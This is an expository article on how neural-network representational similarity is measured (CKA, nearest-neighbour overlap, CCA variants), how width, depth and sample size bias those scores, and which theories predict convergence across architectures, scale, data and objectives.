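# How architecture, scale, data and objective affect whether neural networks learn similar representations

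## Learned representations and how their similarity is measured

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural networks arrange the same inputs in the same way internally. Networks that share no weights, and sometimes no training data, can still arrange inputs similarly, and researchers disagree about which part of training is responsible. The question drew wide attention after Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. Any answer depends on how similarity is measured.

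A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. If a network's fifth layer has 512 neurons, that layer produces 512 activations for a photograph of a cat. The vector of these activations is the layer's representation of the photograph. The representations of n photographs form a matrix with n rows, one per photograph, and 512 columns, one per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices and returns a single score.

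The photographs in this exercise are the comparison inputs. They need not come from either network's training data, and the two networks can receive different inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the vision model an image and the language model its caption. Transformers produce a separate vector for every word fragment or image patch, so the experimenter must choose how to get a single vector from a layer. For language models, Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors over the whole caption. When they used only the last vector, they found no strong agreement with vision models. A similarity score therefore depends on this choice as well as on the layer.

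Representations are also distinct from outputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two classifiers can produce the same outputs while representing their inputs quite differently internally. It is safer to infer different representations from very different outputs, because some layer must then differ too, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference.

### Why neuron-by-neuron comparison fails

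Column 17 of one matrix has no particular connection to column 17 of the other. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse likewise leaves the next layer's output unchanged. The axes a network uses to represent its inputs are therefore largely arbitrary. Also, if one layer has 512 neurons and the other has 2,048, the neurons can't be paired one to one.

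Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, gave a simple demonstration. They trained two small networks on the same toy regression task from different random starting weights and plotted the most active neurons of each. The curves looked unrelated. After the authors had searched for the best-matching combinations of neurons, the leading curves from the two networks were almost identical, apart from some flipped signs. (Matching single neurons do exist: Huh and colleagues cite work that found neurons with the same activation pattern across a range of vision models. They are not a basis for comparing whole layers.)

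Two networks' representations can be compared in ways that do not depend on their axes. Some measures compare the relations among inputs, such as whether both networks place the cat closer to the dog than to the lorry, and by how much. Others look for the best alignment between the two sets of axes.

### Three kinds of measure

Let X and Y be the two matrices, with n rows each and any number of columns, and shift every column so that its mean is zero. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, is

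CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. Build the n-by-n table XXᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between every pair of inputs in the first network, and build YYᵀ for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. It equals 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating a representation, reordering its neurons or multiplying everything by a constant leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching one direction more than another does not, and directions in which the inputs vary a lot count for more.

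Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) discards most of this information. For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in each representation, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and average the shared fraction:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The score depends only on which neighbours appear in each list, not on their exact distances or order. Distorting a representation therefore does not change the score if each list keeps the same neighbours.

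The oldest family rests on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds the weighted combination of X's columns and the weighted combination of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, records that correlation as ρ₁, then looks for the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With p the smaller of the two widths, the plain score is the mean, (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ. Two variants deal with noisy directions:

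- SVCCA first reduces each matrix to the principal components that explain 99 percent of its variance, and then takes the mean correlation.
- PWCCA, from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, takes a weighted mean, Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ. The weight αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| adds up how strongly the i-th combination hᵢ overlaps with each original neuron xⱼ.

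Plain CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps, including stretches and rotations. SVCCA has this invariance only if the map preserves the subspace spanned by the retained components. PWCCA lacks it because its weights depend on the individual neurons.

Researchers disagreed early on about whether a similarity score should change when a representation is stretched. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues wanted measures that are unaffected by invertible linear maps, and there is a good argument for this, since the next layer can undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that the scale of a direction affects what a network learns, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar high-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues also proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there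 are comparison inputs, any measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score.

Their practical test used ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starts. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. CKA found that layer 99.3 percent of the time, PWCCA 11.1 percent, SVCCA 9.9 percent and mean CCA 1.4 percent. With about ten layers per network, the CCA scores are no better than guessing. On transformers, though, all the measures passed. The test depends only on which layer scores highest, so I would not take it as proof that CKA's absolute values mean anything in particular.

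### A worked example

As an example, two models might each have a layer with a single neuron, so that each representation is one number. For pictures of a whale, a cat, a dog and a lorry, model A produces 0, 2, 3 and 15, while model B produces 0, 12, 13 and 15. Model A separates the lorry from the animals, and model B separates the whale from the things found on land.

With k = 1, the neighbour lists are identical, so mKNN is 1. In both models the whale's nearest neighbour is the cat, the cat's is the dog, the dog's is the cat and the lorry's is the dog.

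To compute CKA, we first subtract each model's mean, which is 5 for model A and 10 for model B. Model A becomes −5, −3, −2, 10 and model B becomes −10, 2, 3, 5. The products sum to 50 − 6 − 6 + 50 = 88, and the squares sum to 138 in each model, so CKA = 88² / (138 × 138) ≈ 0.41. With one neuron per layer, CCA reduces to the ordinary correlation, 88/138 ≈ 0.64. As the lorry in model A and the whale in model B move further out, CKA falls towards 0.11 while mKNN stays at 1.

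The overlap also depends on k. At k = 2 it drops to 0.75, because the second neighbour of both the cat and the dog is the whale in one model and the lorry in the other. At k = 3 it returns to 1, but only because every input's list now contains all the other inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes the same trivial limit for real models as k approaches the number of comparison inputs.

An example of the opposite disagreement is just as easy to construct. Suppose one model places four inputs at the corners of a rectangle 11 wide and 10 high, and a second model places them at the corresponding corners of a rectangle 10 wide and 11 high. Every input's nearest neighbour changes, so mKNN at k = 1 is 0. CKA is 0.98, and CCA is exactly 1 because rescaling the width and height turns one rectangle into the other.

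Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, observe that a full match in global geometry implies a match in neighbourhoods, while the converse fails. The rectangles add a caution: the implication holds for a perfect match, and a CKA merely close to 1 does not guarantee it. Nor does a CKA of 0.4 mean more agreement than an mKNN of 0.2, as the two scales are not comparable. (Unrelated models do not score exactly zero on either, which is a separate problem.)

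Similarity measures can be local or global, and they can compare which points are near each other or how far apart the points are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) combines these two distinctions into four separate questions about any pair of models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, go further and rank the measures by strictness. They note that a distortion can lower CKA even if it keeps all distances in the same order, and so leaves every neighbour list intact.

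The kind of agreement that matters depends on the purpose. Huh and colleagues preferred mKNN because the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also report that they tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend, so they chose mKNN after seeing some results. However, most of the measures they tried correlated highly with one another across 78 vision models.

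### Four factors

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. Researchers who study similarity mostly examine architecture, data and the objective (the quantity that training optimises), and treat scale (a network's width and depth) as a separate factor.

- **Architecture:** ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared after training on the same image collection, JFT-300M. The ResNet is a convolutional network, whose early neurons respond only to a small part of the image. The vision transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first layer.
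- **Scale:** a narrow and a wide copy of one convolutional network, both with the same training images. Kornblith and colleagues built a series of these.
- **Data:** one network that learned from ImageNet, mostly photographs of objects, and another that learned from Places-365, photographs of scenes. Huh and colleagues cite this pair from a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi.
- **Objective:** a supervised network, which learned to predict human labels, and a self-supervised one, whose training target came from the images themselves.

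Networks that match in architecture, scale, data and objective can still learn different representations, because the learning rule also matters. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture and dataset but different learning rates and random initializations, and the networks fell into five distinct groups.

### Three claims behind the word "convergence"

Papers use "convergence" for at least three claims, including that two models are similar, meaning their score is high or higher than chance, and that similarity rises with some factor, such as size or capability. Either of these can be true without the other. Models that score 0.6 with one another at every size are similar but not converging. If their score instead climbs from 0.05 to 0.15, they are converging, though they still differ in most respects. The Platonic hypothesis is that similarity rises, with a further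 conjecture about where the rise ends.

Some claims of convergence concern a single network. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues compared each layer during training with its own final state and reported that networks "converge to final representations from the bottom up". This is better called settling, because a layer can settle early into a state that no other network shares. Morcos and colleagues use "converge" in one abstract both for wide networks that reach more similar solutions and for recurrent networks whose lower layers settle first. "Convergence" is most useful when it refers only to similarity between networks that rises with some factor.

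### What each kind of study can establish

Theory can prove that similarity must arise, but only under assumptions that often describe networks much simpler than those in use. Comparing finished models layer by layer shows where two networks match, but not which of their differences explains a mismatch. Controlled training, in which the experimenter changes one factor and holds the rest fixed, gives the most direct evidence about causes, but it is expensive and so tends to involve small networks. Surveys of public models cover large systems and many designs, but researchers can't control how those models differ. Checkpoint studies, which compare copies saved during training, show when similarity appears, but explaining why it appears requires a controlled comparison.

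It is hard to isolate the effect of one factor in a survey of trained models because developers do not vary one thing at a time. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, grouped 64 vision models by objective, data, architecture and size. Only models trained on images paired with text used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was supervised, so an apparent effect of the objective may be partly an effect of the data. Among the 78 vision models of Huh and colleagues, the objective varied with the architecture. Every trained ResNet had a contrastive objective, which pulls matching views of an image together, while all the models trained on classification or image-text matching were vision transformers. A difference between contrastive and supervised models could therefore just as well come from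 the architecture.

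## How width, depth and sample size distort similarity scores

Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead if the similarity score depends on the size of the networks. CKA rises with width even when two representations are unrelated, which Gröger and colleagues call the width confounder. If wide copies of a network have a higher CKA with each other than narrow copies trained on the same images, they may have learned more similar representations, or the score may be higher just because they are wider. Gröger and colleagues also describe a related problem with depth. When a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the best match, deeper models get more chances at a high score.

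### Width

The numerator of CKA sums the squared covariances between each neuron in one representation and each neuron in the other. If every activation is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the true covariances are all zero, but the measured ones are not, because the number of inputs, n, is finite. Gröger and colleagues prove that each squared measured covariance averages 1/(n − 1). Squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling, so if each representation has d neurons, the d² pairs add up to about d²/n.

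The denominator does the same sum within each network. Each neuron has a covariance of 1 with itself, which contributes d in total, and chance covariances between different neurons add another d²/n. So for unrelated representations

CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

The expected CKA between two random matrices of equal width is about 0.09 with 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs. It rises to 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and approaches 1 as the layers get wider still. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) uses an approximation that also covers unequal widths. It compares a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 neurons with others that have between 10 and 250,000 neurons. The expected CKA under this approximation is 0.07 for the narrowest and 0.71 for the widest.

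In a noise layer of large width d, an input's dot product with itself is about d, while its dot products with other inputs are only around √d in size. As d grows, the two n-by-n tables of dot products therefore look increasingly alike, with large, nearly equal numbers on the diagonal and comparatively small ones elsewhere.

The inflation also affects models that really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two noise representations that share part of their signal, so that their true CKA is some value c below 1. They prove that the measured CKA still goes to 1 as width increases with n fixed. The derivation above extends to this case and gives roughly (c + d/n) / (1 + d/n). For c = 0.25:

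| Neurons per input (d/n) | CKA, unrelated | CKA, true value 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A related pair of narrow layers (0.32) therefore scores lower than an unrelated pair of wide ones (0.50). The ratios in the table are realistic, since d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8 when Gröger and colleagues repeated the image-text experiment of Huh and colleagues with 1,024 image-caption pairs.

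The table overstates the problem for real activations because they are not uniform noise. For them, the d in the formula should be an effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. This is small when a few directions hold most of the variance. A layer with 8,000 neurons but an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance-level CKA of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. Width still matters in practice, though. Gröger and colleagues found that within two families of vision transformers whose members differed only in width, the chance level rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (a correlation of 0.88).

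The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) expected between unrelated models does not depend on their width. Each neighbour on one model's list has a k/(n − 1) chance of appearing on the other's, so the expected mKNN is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01.

### Sample size

Comparing models on more inputs lowers the chance level of both measures. For mKNN, it also changes what the score measures. *Back into Plato's Cave* compares the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA at k = 10 and reports an overlap of 0.135 when the neighbours come from 1,024 image-caption pairs, but 0.008 when they come from 15 million. With few candidates, both models may pick the same rough match because nothing closer exists. With millions, the vision model can match a photo of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model can match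 the photo's caption to one about the same make of car.

Chance can't explain this drop, since the chance level is below 0.01 even in the small set. A large set also doesn't lower every score, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The image-text overlap also stayed stable when k was set to one percent of the set size. mKNN at k = 10 is therefore a coarse test on a thousand inputs and a very fine one on a million, so the two scores are not comparable.

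### Depth

Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. Let μ be the average score of an unrelated pair of layers and σ a measure of how widely such scores scatter. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected best score among M unrelated pairs satisfies

E[best of M] ≤ μ + Cσ√(ln M),

where C is a constant (3 is large enough). The square root of a logarithm grows slowly: going from 144 to 2,304 pairs raises √(ln M) only from 2.2 to 2.8. The formula is also a ceiling. It holds however strongly the layers correlate, and because neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other, the real inflation is usually smaller. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would lie about 2.6σ above the average and the best of 2,304 about 3.5σ.

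How much this matters depends on σ. For mKNN with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, σ is about 0.001 if the overlaps of different inputs are independent. Even the best of 2,304 unrelated pairs would then score about 0.013, far below 0.135. CKA is more affected because its chance level is higher and deeper models also tend to be wider. In a simulation with pure noise and eight neurons per input, Gröger and colleagues found higher best-layer CKA for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

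### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues' remedy applies to any similarity measure with a known maximum. This is how it works for one pair of layers when the maximum is 1.

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that one model's cat is now paired with, say, the other model's lorry, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. The authors recommend at least 200 shuffles.
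3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position 0.95(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201.
4. Rescale the real score: calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A score no higher than the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling leaves the width and variances of each representation as they were and breaks only the link between the two models, so τ rises with width just as s does. In the table above, rescaling each related score by the unrelated score in the same row gives back 0.25 all three times. (The actual procedure gives slightly less, because τ lies a little above the average shuffled score.)

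If a researcher reports the highest score among many layer pairs, the shuffled scores have to go through the same selection. For each of K shuffles, the researcher applies one reordering to every layer of the second model, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs and keeps the highest. These K values set the threshold. Using the same reordering for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then picked the best, the result still rose with depth. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses the full procedure for its own measures. Calibration removes most of the rise of CKA with language-model capability but hardly changes the rise of mKNN.

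The shuffled baseline represents no relationship at all, so two models can score above it even if their representations share little. They could do so just by both separating indoor from outdoor scenes. All 204 pairs of vision and language models in the image-text experiment scored above it on both CKA and mKNN. Calibration also doesn't supply a ground-truth scale, as Gröger and colleagues acknowledge. The worked example had a known true value of 0.25 only because it was built that way. For real networks, a calibrated 0.2 has no fixed meaning, and CKA and mKNN remain on different scales.

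The procedure also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the comparison set has ten frames from each of a hundred videos, shuffling the frames freely breaks up the groups and makes the threshold invalid. The shuffles then have to preserve the grouping, for example by exchanging whole videos.

### Debiased CKA

For CKA alone there is a quicker correction, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. Define

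H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). Dropping the diagonal removes the entries that made all wide representations seem similar, and the other terms correct for centring. Unrelated representations then score around zero, sometimes slightly below.

Murphy and colleagues show the effect of debiasing using brain scans of people looking at pictures. Ordinary CKA between the visual cortex and the layers of an image classifier was high, but nearly as high after the researchers shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the matched ones. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a representation raised ordinary CKA but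 not debiased CKA.

Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated CKA closely tracks debiased CKA for single pairs of layers. However, debiasing corrects only for the limited number of inputs, not for the search over layers or for unrecorded neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that recording only some of the neurons can make scores arbitrarily low, even for perfectly aligned representations. This is mostly a problem for brain recordings, because researchers can usually read every activation of an artificial network.

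### Dominant directions, outliers and inherited similarity

Some distortions have little to do with chance, and neither correction removes them. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write CKA in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²),

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the components uᵢ and vⱼ of the two representations. Multiplying the variances gives the largest components enormous weight. Suppose each representation has one direction with variance 10 and ten directions with variance 1. If the two models agree on the large direction and on nothing else, CKA is 100/110, or 0.91, although half of the variance in each model is unrelated to the other. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirms this squared dependence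 on variance in five sets of neural recordings. Some researchers therefore whiten the representations first, which means rescaling all directions to equal variance.

A few inputs can create such a direction. In some large image classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues traced long runs of near-identical layers to a few images that shared a feature such as background colour. Leaving out the most extreme 10 percent of images removed the pattern in all three networks they examined, and leaving out 1 percent was enough in one of them.

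Outliers can also lower CKA, as the lorry and the whale did in the one-neuron example. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) derives the limit that CKA approaches when two copies of a representation are identical except for a single point, which is moved further and further away in one copy. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and a point of average length, the formula gives a CKA of about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points still match exactly.

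Similar inputs can also raise similarity scores. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels tend to get similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured first-layer CKA on 20 small images. Two networks with randomized weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and its fine-tuned copy scored 0.95. They then used linear regression to remove the part of each table of dot products that pixel similarity predicts. The resulting deconfounded CKA was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

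With so few images, the width confounder probably contributed to the original scores too. But Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test, distinguishing pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified at most 28 percent. Neither worked in the last four blocks. Deconfounding also needs a common input space, so it can't be applied directly to images and captions. It may also remove similarity that the networks learned, if what they learned tracks pixel similarity.

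Shuffling does not solve this problem, because it breaks the match between inputs, so inherited similarity counts as real. Gröger and colleagues did get a calibrated CKA of zero for unrelated random networks given the same Gaussian noise, but noise lacks the groups of similar images found in a photo collection.

### What to check before accepting that a factor raises similarity

- The chance level of every pair in the comparison. This is essential when the factor is width or model size. If only the data or the objective changes, the nominal width stays the same, but the effective dimension may not, and the chance level of CKA moves with it.
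- How the authors chose the layers. Either they fixed the layer in advance or they put the shuffled scores through the same search.
- Whether the number of comparison inputs, and k for mKNN, is the same throughout, and whether the result holds at several values of k.
- Whether the effect survives without the most extreme inputs, and on a measure that does not weight directions by their variance.
- What untrained networks of the same design score on the same inputs.
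- In image-text comparisons, how much depends on the particular captions. A caption records only some of what is in a picture, and models differ in how strongly they react to its incidental details. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for this by using several captions per image. In two datasets, the correction changed both the ranking of the models and the interpretation of the trend with scale.

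## Theoretical reasons for convergence and divergence

Since networks with identical outputs can have different representations, a theory of convergence has to explain why training would favour similar ones. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) calculated how much the hidden representations can vary without changing the outputs in a simple case, a linear network with one hidden layer. The network turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Changing the axes of the hidden layer replaces W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q. The outputs stay the same, but the dot products between hidden representations generally change, and so does CKA. For one task, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still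 solved the task as well as any linear network could.

Good generalization and robustness to noisy inputs do not make the dot products between representations unique. Braun and colleagues prove that the dot products become unique if the network must also have the smallest possible weights. Robustness to noise in the weights also restricts them. Arguments for convergence differ mainly in which condition they assume instead.

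### Three selection arguments

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. One is the multitask argument, which holds that each training example and each task constrains the representation, so fewer representations satisfy all the constraints as data and tasks increase. By this argument, data and objective determine how much networks converge. Huh and colleagues regard contrastive learning and next-word prediction as many tasks in one, and expect such objectives to narrow the set of possible representations more than ImageNet classification does. They also accept that special-purpose systems, such as a protein-structure predictor and a lane-following car, may learn representations with little in common.

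This argument is incomplete because adding tasks to the linear network adds rows to W₂ but leaves Q free. More tasks therefore determine more of the information that a representation must contain, but not how the representation arranges it.

According to the capacity argument, scale is the decisive factor in whether networks learn similar representations. If an optimal representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and will end up with different approximations, while larger networks can get closer to it, even if their architectures differ. This requires plenty of data and good optimization, and if the networks have different objectives, those objectives must have similar optima. But when many solutions are equally good, a larger network can express more of them, so increasing scale may not lead to convergence.

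Huh and colleagues use simplicity bias to explain convergence. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even without explicit regularization, and they hypothesize that this bias strengthens with size. But "simple" can mean several things. In the linear network, minimizing the weights gives dot products between hidden representations that reflect both the input statistics and the task, whereas minimizing the hidden activations together with the output weights gives dot products that reflect only the task. Two networks could therefore each find the simplest solution by one of these standards and still learn different representations.

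### A proof for linear networks

There is one setting in which the training algorithm provably does the selecting. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data. To a first approximation, SGD minimizes

E[ℓ] + η E‖∇ℓ‖²,

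where ℓ is the loss on one example, ∇ℓ its gradient and η the learning rate. Among solutions with equally low loss, SGD thus favours the one with the smallest gradients.

In a network with two layers of one weight each, multiplying w₁ by s and dividing w₂ by s leaves the output unchanged, but it divides the gradient for w₁ by s and multiplies the gradient for w₂ by s. If the mean squared gradients were initially A and B, the penalty becomes A/s² + Bs². This has a single minimum, at s⁴ = A/B, so minimizing the penalty fixes how scale is divided between the two weights. When the weights are matrices, the same balancing prevents a representation from being stretched more in some directions than others, leaving only rotations and overall scale free.

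One theorem covers two deep linear networks that can differ in width, depth and random initialization. One network can receive inputs x and the other Zx, where Z is any invertible matrix, as a rough model of the same data presented as images and as text. For any pair of examples, the dot product between their representations is then the same in every layer of both networks, up to a constant. In this setting, the learning rule determines whether the representations match, regardless of architecture or input format.

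The conditions are strict. Both networks must learn the same targets, every layer must be wide enough to carry the target function, and the errors that remain after training must be independent of the input. Z must also lose no information, whereas a caption leaves out most of the information in a picture. Ziyin and Chuang add that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shifts the layers towards a different balance.

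### Contravariance theory

Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, which removes some of the freedom that linear networks have. The commonest choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A neuron's response therefore has a kink where its input crosses zero, and no invertible linear map can smooth the kink away. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, use this to formalize an earlier idea of Cao and Yamins, that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones. They need four definitions:

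- Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a one-to-one affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one network's activations, taken before the nonlinearity, into the other's.
- They are strongly aligned if individual neurons match one to one, up to rescaling.
- A ReLU neuron is used if the task's inputs drive it across zero and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.
- The hardness of a task for a layer, m, is the smallest number of used neurons in that layer with which a network of the given general design can reach a given loss.

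One theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. If the task requires at least m neurons in the earlier layer to reach a given loss, and the first network reaches that loss with d neurons there, then at least a fraction m/d of those neurons have an exact counterpart in the other network. For example, if the task requires 384 neurons and the layer has 512, at least three quarters of them must match.

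The "zippering" theorem shows that weak alignment between two networks at a final layer is enough to imply strong alignment at every earlier layer compared, except for a set of weights with measure zero. The networks must have the same depth and both use ReLU or both use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They must also be minimal, which roughly means that no neuron duplicates what others in its layer compute. An extension allows different depths if the layers can still be paired up.

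The decisive factor here is the task, provided that it is hard and both networks solve it in a minimal way. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal, and whether training steers them towards the exceptional weights. Their version for imperfect matches is also hard to apply. It guarantees that the share of neurons matched to accuracy θ is at least

1 − e² ∏L² / ((1 − θ)² d),

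where e is the mismatch at the final layer and each L bounds how much the mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it. The authors did not calculate these bounds for any real network. If every L were 2, the squared mismatch could grow a millionfold over ten layers, and the guarantee would be empty unless the final layers matched almost perfectly.

Strong alignment does not guarantee a high CKA either. If one network has ten copies of a neuron and the other has one, an affine map can correct for the copies, but CKA gives that neuron's direction far more weight in the first network. In transformers, the theory yields matches between individual neurons only inside the feedforward parts. In the attention parts, the match is between whole attention heads, which move information between input positions. The residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, is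 only weakly aligned. The paper also distinguishes its claim from the Platonic hypothesis, which extends to networks that learn different tasks.

### The infinite-width limit

Mean-field theory gives a reason to expect wider networks to learn more similar representations. In this theory, each neuron in a very wide layer behaves like an independent draw from a distribution that doesn't depend on the network's random initialization. The dot product between two inputs' representations, divided by the number of neurons N, is an average over these neurons, so it approaches a fixed value as N grows. The random error is about 1/√N, so quadrupling the width halves it. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, note that sufficiently wide networks should therefore have identical tables of these dot products.

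The prediction depends on how the designer scales the network's output. Simon and colleagues describe two limits. If the final-layer weights shrink in proportion to 1/√N, the hidden representations barely change during training. Two such networks would still agree, but only on the representation their shared architecture produced before training. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/N, the hidden layers must change substantially to fit the data. This is called feature learning, and agreement in this limit reflects what the networks learned.

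Even then, the limit is specific to one combination of architecture, data, objective and training schedule, so the theory doesn't require a wide convolutional network and a wide transformer to approach the same limit. The theory also applies to a fixed training time, and Vyas and colleagues found that the width needed for agreement grows with training length and task difficulty. The theory is less settled for depth. In residual networks, scaling each layer's contribution by 1/depth leads to a different limit than scaling it by 1/√depth, and Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two scalings.

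### Geometry from co-occurrence statistics

It is sometimes possible to derive the shape of a representation directly from the data. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, do this for word embedding models, which give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur in the same stretch of text, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. The relevant matrix is

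M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)) ≈ log(P_ij / P_iP_j),

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. For the months of the year, the derivation goes as follows.

1. Training makes the word vectors encode the largest eigenvectors of M. With enough dimensions, the dot products between the vectors reproduce M itself.
2. How often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the 12-by-12 table for the months is therefore the previous row shifted by one place.
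3. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves, so a month's coordinates are waves evaluated at its position in the year.
4. Co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance, over some characteristic length σ. The wave with n cycles per year then has a variance proportional to 1/(1 + π²n²σ²), with σ in half-years. For σ = 1, the yearly wave has nearly four times the variance of the half-yearly one.

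The two strongest components of the representations of months are a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, which together trace a circle. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so their representations form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model.

The circle of months does not depend on sentences that mention two months. After all month-month entries were deleted from the Wikipedia matrix, 1,000-dimensional vectors for its 25,000 words still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season, and the eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, so losing 144 entries makes little difference. Two networks could therefore learn the same geometry from texts that differ in many details.

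Huh and colleagues extend a similar argument across kinds of data. They show that when a contrastive learner is optimally trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together, the dot product of their representations equals log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)) plus a constant. If images and words correspond one to one to the same underlying events, their co-occurrence probabilities are equal, and so are the optimal dot products. To check this, they derived a layout of colours from co-occurrences in photographs and obtained roughly the same one as from language models. They acknowledge that the one-to-one assumption is demanding, since a picture can't easily convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech".

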